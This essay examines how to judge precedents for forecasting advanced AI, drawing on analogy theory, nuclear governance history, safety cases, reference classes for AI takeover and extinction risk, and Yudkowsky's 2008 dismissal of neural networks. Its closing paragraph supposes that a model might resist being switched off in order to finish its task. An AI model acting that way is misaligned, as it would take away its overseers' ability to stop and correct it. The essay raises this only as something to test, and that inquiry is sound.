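A good record of predicting benchmark scores might not carry over to predicting what advanced AI will do. The people who underestimated those scores correctly expected little effect on the wider economy, so the skill doesn't reliably transfer even to other questions about the next year or two. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as people who expected this to take longer. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

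In a more direct test, the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, including risks from AI. This isn't strong evidence that the two skills are unrelated, because only 38 questions had resolved and the most and least accurate groups differed very little in accuracy, which makes any connection hard to detect. But it does mean nobody can yet use the short-run scores to decide between the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI and the superforecasters' much lower one.

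AI systems that make forecasts don't solve this problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best ones now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they have also underestimated AI progress. Earlier in 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem during the year. When researchers told an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress, it gave higher numbers for every question about AI without working out what those views implied.

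Schurz's guarantee applies to total losses and counts every forecast equally, so it gives the least protection when a single forecast matters most. After 2,000 forecasts, weighted averaging with four methods could have lost 37 points more than the best method. A single forecast can lose at most one point, so weighted averaging could be completely wrong about whether the first superhuman AI would obey its operators and still meet the guarantee. An insurer can make up for one bad forecast with thousands of good ones, but people may have no chance to make up for a bad forecast about a superhuman AI.

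Near-term forecasting records could still help if rival views of advanced AI made different predictions about the next few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, but regards extending track records to distant questions as an open problem. One useful question from the 2022 tournament, due to resolve in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The result will be evidence about whose view of AI's arrival is better, but it won't show whether the AI is dangerous. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favour the experts' view by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.1 to 1.

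## How can precedents about AI be rejected selectively and on principle?

Judges reject precedents selectively as part of their job. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a drinks manufacturer owed a duty of care to a woman who said she had fallen ill after finding a dead snail in her ginger beer. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness might harm customers, and customers had no chance to examine the drink first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes one court that applied the decision to engineers whose careless repairs made a lift collapse, and another that refused to apply it to a defective crane because the workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

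The judges had a reason for the duty of care, and they asked whether that reason still held in each new case. They didn't go by overall resemblance, on which a crane seems closer to a bottle of ginger beer than a lift repair does, since both the crane and the bottle were manufactured. People who want to keep some precedents for AI and drop others can use the same test. Their task is harder in one way, because forecasters can't settle a question by deciding it, as a court does, and may still turn out to be wrong.

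### Hesse and Bartha on good analogies

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies as tables with two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the new. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns. Vertical relations hold within a column, for example when one feature of the familiar case causes another. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, and she rejected an analogy if the new case lacked something essential to them.

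The discovery of the painkiller meperidine shows why some similarities support a prediction and others don't. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for muscle spasms. Meperidine made mice curl their tails into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine, and its chemical structure resembled morphine's. Schaumann guessed that it would relieve pain too, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed this. Morphine is also a white powder, but so are flour and chalk, and nobody expects them to relieve pain. Schaumann relied on similarities that seemed to be associated with morphine's effects on the nervous system.

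The philosopher Paul Bartha thought that Hesse's account relied too heavily on horizontal relations. According to *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, he focused instead on the different kinds of link between the shared features and the predicted one. The link need not be causal. A curled tail doesn't cause pain relief, for example, and mathematical facts don't cause one another. Yet because the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, it is reasonable to guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area.

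Bartha sets two main requirements for an analogy. The person making it must state a link, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the predicted one. There must also be no critical difference, which is a known difference in a feature that the link depends on. These requirements are weaker than those of Norton's theory, which Bartha summarizes as requiring a local fact to power each inference. They still exclude a great deal, because many people who compare AI with something else never state a link.

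### The extrapolator's circle

People seem to need to know how the new case works to tell whether a difference is critical. But if they knew that, they wouldn't need a precedent. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Economists face it when they try to apply the results of an experiment to a different population. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that some of their recent methods require so much information about the new population that economists could work out the effect from that information alone.

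One way to avoid the circle is to assume that a result carries over unless someone knows of a reason it shouldn't. Steel calls this simple induction. Trott points out that this assumption makes extrapolation easier to justify when people know less, because they know of fewer differences. Anyone who treats electricity or human evolution as the default precedent for AI, and leaves it to others to prove that AI is different, benefits from ignorance in this way.

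Steel proposes dividing a process into stages and comparing only the stages where the two cases are likely to differ in ways that affect the result. He calls this comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds on food. They caused cancer in rats but not in mice, and scientists wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans. People exposed to aflatoxins did get more cancer, but something else might have explained that, and it would have been unethical to expose people deliberately to find out.

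Researchers therefore compared how each species processes the poison. The first stage was similar in all three, though faster in mice. At the second stage, mice were extremely good at making the poison harmless, but rats and humans were not, so rats were the better model. The researchers also found that the poison damaged DNA in rat liver cells in a way that led to mutations, and that it caused the same mutations in human cells in the laboratory. They learned this without first having to know whether aflatoxins cause cancer in people.

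Checking a late stage of the process could also save work. If any important earlier difference would show up there, finding no difference is evidence that the earlier stages match too.

Advanced AI is harder to study than the human liver because nobody has a sample of it to test. But forecasters can already examine some stages of the processes they make forecasts about, including the companies that would build advanced AI, the supply of chips, and the offices that would use it. If a precedent is doubtful at one of those stages, they can investigate now, but they have to leave the question open if the doubt arises because nobody knows how a superhuman system would behave.

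A new technology can also change the process that forecasters are tracing. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained, including labourers with little land. Then landowners needed to harvest more quickly and found that renting machines was better than hiring workers, so wages suffered. Landowners also had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses that had secured their supply of labour. An accurate study of the project's early effects would have been a poor guide to the later ones. Studies of AI in offices where people do most of the work could likewise be a poor guide to offices where they don't.

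### A procedure for testing precedents

People first need to say what kind of inference they are making. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, noticed that his colleagues used "outside view" to mean many different things, including taking a frequency from a reference class, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and distrusting a claim because it sounded like science fiction. He listed one well-known model of when AI would arrive as both an outside view and an inside view, because people had called it both.

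Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of these uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, though the experiments that earned the outside view its reputation were about reference classes. He advised people to drop the phrase and name the method they were using. Yudkowsky replied that they would probably start calling everything "reference class forecasting". He may be right, but others could then at least ask which class they were using and why. The advice is also useful because the methods have different weaknesses. A trend can mislead when its causes change, while a comparison with a single past case gives no frequency and depends entirely on the link between that case and AI.

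Once the method is clear, the ideas of Hesse, Bartha and Steel suggest a procedure:

1. Name the feature of AI that the precedent is supposed to predict.
2. State the link that produced this feature in the past case.
3. Look for differences that would affect the link, starting at the stages where the two cases are most likely to differ.
4. Apply the same standard to precedents that favour the other side.

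*The Outside View isn't magic* discusses a case where the second and third steps settle whether a precedent applies. Governments that reward schools for higher test scores often get higher scores without better education, and command economies had similar trouble with production targets. These precedents depend on the people who gain from a better measure also being able to manipulate it. They don't apply to a central bank trying to raise a country's GDP, because that condition isn't met. A shoe manufacturer's sales, for example, are far too small a part of GDP for the owner to falsify them in the hope of changing interest rates.

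The precedent from schools applies to AI benchmarks. Developers gain from high scores and can raise them by training models on similar tasks, whether or not the models become more useful. AI companies differ from schools in many ways, but none of these differences seems to weaken the link between rewarding high scores and training for the test.

The same essay rejects Hanson's series of growth modes on the ground that farming and industry already have separate explanations, so probably nothing ties them together. A commenter replied that the last few transitions might share a cause, such as a change in how innovations spread. Hanson's forecast needs such a link, and historians can look for evidence of it. This turns the dispute into one about economic history, which is much better than trading rival reference classes.

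The fourth step is included because people look harder for differences between AI and a precedent when they dislike the precedent. For instance, people who worry about AI may reject past inventions as precedents but accept extinct species.

### The nuclear comparison

Researchers who study how governments should control AI often look to the history of nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly, and that people disagree about its risks. These differences affect some of the works' many separate inferences much more than others. If any large difference were enough to reject a precedent, we would have to reject all of the lessons.

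Soviet spies obtained important ideas from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, despite its tight security. Toby Ord infers that AI developers can't rely on a secret lead, so they shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build a powerful system. Ideas leak from such projects because many people have to know them, rivals badly want them, and one person can pass them on. AI companies seem at least as exposed, since their employees move to competitors and a trained model is a file that a thief could copy. Ord's inference therefore still holds, and these differences from Los Alamos strengthen it. His further claim, that ideas would leak at a similar rate, is weaker, because the rate at Los Alamos depended on a few particular spies.

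In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. One of the works in Hatz's review argues that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and infers that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that makes one country's lead permanent. This inference depends on the idea that a country that hopes to catch up has little reason to agree to stay behind. The fact that AI is software doesn't affect that reasoning, but it would matter if the country that was behind had given up hope of catching up, or feared the technology more than it feared its rival.

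This inference also holds, but only as a warning. Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics also weakened support for the plan, and we can't tell from a single case how much each contributed. The later Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons was more successful, perhaps because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further.

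The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a weak precedent for an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors can check what a country is doing because nuclear material is physical, scarce and radioactive. Software is none of these, and anyone can copy it in seconds, so the main reason IAEA inspections work doesn't apply to AI. Critics also mention the role of private companies, but this matters less because the IAEA already inspects privately owned power stations. An AI inspectorate could still succeed, but the IAEA's record is not a good reason to expect it to.

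Several researchers propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control plutonium and enriched uranium, because in both cases building the dangerous technology requires a scarce physical input from a small number of suppliers. The comparison holds fairly well for training the most advanced models. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and developers can release a trained model for anyone to run, which has no equivalent in nuclear technology.

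The IAEA has for decades used 8 kg as the amount of plutonium that might be enough for a bomb, but the computing power needed to train a model to a given level keeps falling. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, someone could train an equally capable model with 1/27 of the computing power after three years. The nuclear precedent therefore supports controls that delay the spread of a dangerous AI capability, but it gives much less reason to expect them to prevent it.

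Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison is useful even without a close similarity, because it supplies concepts, shows what won't work for AI, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. This seems right about concepts and proposals. For example, some researchers have adapted mutual assured destruction to suggest that countries could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Nuclear history helps people ask sensible questions about this proposal, such as whether each side could detect what the other was doing, but it isn't evidence that the threat would work.

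A precedent used as a warning still has to resemble the AI case in the relevant respect, because a warning is a prediction. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, should worry AI diplomats only if the reasons for it are likely to recur.

Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, describe another use that needs no prediction. A "generative" analogy suggests a research strategy. After scientists described the structure of DNA in 1953, the physicist George Gamow treated its relation to proteins as a problem in code-breaking, which led to fruitful research. Ratti and Zuchowski want people who evaluate machine learning to learn from clinical research, where scientists can establish that a drug works without fully understanding how. Researchers can test such a strategy by trying it, so they don't need much evidence for the analogy in advance.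 But the record of generative analogies probably looks better than it should because, as Ratti and Zuchowski observe, scientists usually abandon the ones that fail without documenting them.

### Arguing that a system is safe because a similar one was

Some precedents for an AI system are much closer than nuclear weapons. Developers sometimes argue that a new system is safe because an earlier, similar system was. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include this as one form of safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Their example is a new diagnostic tool with the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developers infer that the new tool is safe too.

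Lee and colleagues warn that such arguments need a careful account of how the systems are similar and become weaker as the systems diverge. Even their own example may need more care than they give it. If the old tool was safe partly because doctors noticed its mistakes, its safety also depended on the interface. A new screen that made the tool's answers look more certain could lead doctors to check them less often, and the same model would then do more harm.

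The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, failed in a similar way. Its makers reused software from earlier machines that had a good record, but left out much of the hardware that had prevented overdoses when the software went wrong. The Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Although its software closely matched the old software, the earlier machines had been safe because of their hardware.

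The argument also fails if the older system wasn't safe. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that people who claim a system is "no worse than the existing system" often don't say whether anyone has established that the existing system is safe.

### How much the choice of precedents matters

A forecast can depend heavily on how the forecaster selects precedents. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. He calls the work rough and says that nobody should treat the numbers as final.

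The table gives his weighted averages for the risk over 50 years in four of the classes.

| Reference class | Average |
|---|---|
| Species that died out because a newly capable species appeared | 6.69% |
| Extinction from an invention that seemed threatening | 3.94% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | 2.29% |
| Human extinction from known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.00539% |

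The choice of average matters as well as the choice of class. For the first class, Freitas-Groff also gives a geometric mean of only 0.524%. A geometric mean is less affected by a few high figures.

The figure for inventions comes from a record with no extinctions in it. He uses Carnap's rule with *c* = 1/2, which puts the risk from the next threatening invention at 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* such inventions and no extinction. A list of 81 inventions gives a risk of 0.61%, and a list of seven gives about 6%. These figures roughly match the range he reports. People who agree that no invention has wiped out humanity can therefore give risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten because they disagree about how many inventions once seemed threatening.

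The answer also depends on which feature a forecaster wants to predict. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control ran from 5% to 60%. Someone who says only that precedents show AI to be dangerous, or safe, has skipped the first step of the procedure, which is to specify the feature being predicted.

Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise has some use despite reference class tennis, because people can at least see which classes they have to rely on to get a high or low figure. He finds that the high figures depend most on what humans did to other animals. This is a fair defence, because it lets people argue about whether a particular comparison is any good instead of arguing about a number.

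Asteroids are a relevant precedent because they provide some evidence about how hard it is to kill everyone. But an asteroid can't respond to what survivors do, whereas an AI system with aims of its own might, and this difference is critical if AI systems have such aims. The comparison with animals also depends on whether AI systems have aims of their own. Humans caused many extinctions without intending to, by using land and food that other species needed, and AI systems would do something similar only if they acted on needs that conflicted with ours.

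So the two precedents suggest very different risks, but the case for using either depends on whether AI systems will have aims that conflict with ours, which is still unknown. If they will, the asteroid figure is too low to be a guide, and if they won't, the main reason for using the animal figure is gone. Rejecting one figure doesn't make the other correct. For example, dropping the asteroids would raise Freitas-Groff's overall average, but only because there would be fewer classes to average. Rejecting precedents in this way is more useful for identifying what people need to find out about AI than for producing a probability.

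### A rejection that aged badly

Someone can apply a sound rule and still wrongly dismiss a precedent, as happened with neural networks. A neural network is a program loosely modelled on the brain, in which many simple units pass numbers to one another and training adjusts the strength of their connections. In 2008 Yudkowsky ridiculed people who built such networks and expected them to think because brains do, saying they might as well build a computer shaped like a little person and expect it to walk. He would have accepted the inference only if the networks were as similar to human brains as human brains are to one another.

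Neural networks now write software and solve difficult mathematics problems. That is much more than anyone would expect from a doll, whether or not it counts as thinking. A later reader commented that the passage had aged poorly.

Yudkowsky's rule was that two things that share one property don't have to share another. Hesse and Bartha would agree, since they require a link between the properties. The rule shows that resemblance alone is a bad reason to expect a neural network to think, but it gives no reason to expect failure. People who discard a bad argument should return to what they believed before they heard it, and in 2008 there was no good reason to think an intelligent neural network was as unlikely as a walking doll.

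He also asked for the wrong kind of similarity. Artificial neurons differ from real ones in many ways, but he didn't show that thinking depends on those differences. Requiring a match as close as the one between two human brains would rule out almost every useful analogy, including the one between morphine and meperidine.

Hanson objected at the time that a similarity one person sees as superficial may be causal to someone who understands the right abstractions. In this case, the abstraction was that large numbers of adjustable connections can learn complicated tasks from examples. Banks had used neural networks to read handwriting on cheques since the 1990s, which was already some evidence for it.

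Someone following the procedure in 2008 would have named the predicted feature as the ability to do what people do by thinking, and the link as learning through changes in connections. They would then have found several differences between brains and artificial networks that might be critical, such as the brain's much greater number of connections and the different way it seems to learn. Since nobody knew whether these differences mattered, the right verdict was to leave the question open and build larger networks to find out. Someone who reached that verdict wouldn't have predicted today's systems, but would have had no reason to dismiss them as absurd.

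Yudkowsky's failed prediction doesn't vindicate the people he was criticising either. Some of them expected intelligence to emerge from enough simulated neurons, with no account of how the network would learn to do anything. Better training methods, data and computing power have contributed far more to today's systems than closer imitation of the brain has. In the comments, Yudkowsky said he respected researchers who knew what gradient descent could and couldn't do. Developers now train neural networks using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors.

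The success of neural networks supports the comparison with brains only for the feature it predicted, which is that networks can solve problems as people do. It is no reason to expect networks to want to survive and dominate others. Natural selection gave humans those drives because they helped our ancestors leave descendants, and developers don't produce models that way. A model might still come to resist being switched off for another reason, for instance because it can't finish its task otherwise. People have to test that possibility on AI systems, since the resemblance to brains is no evidence for or against it.
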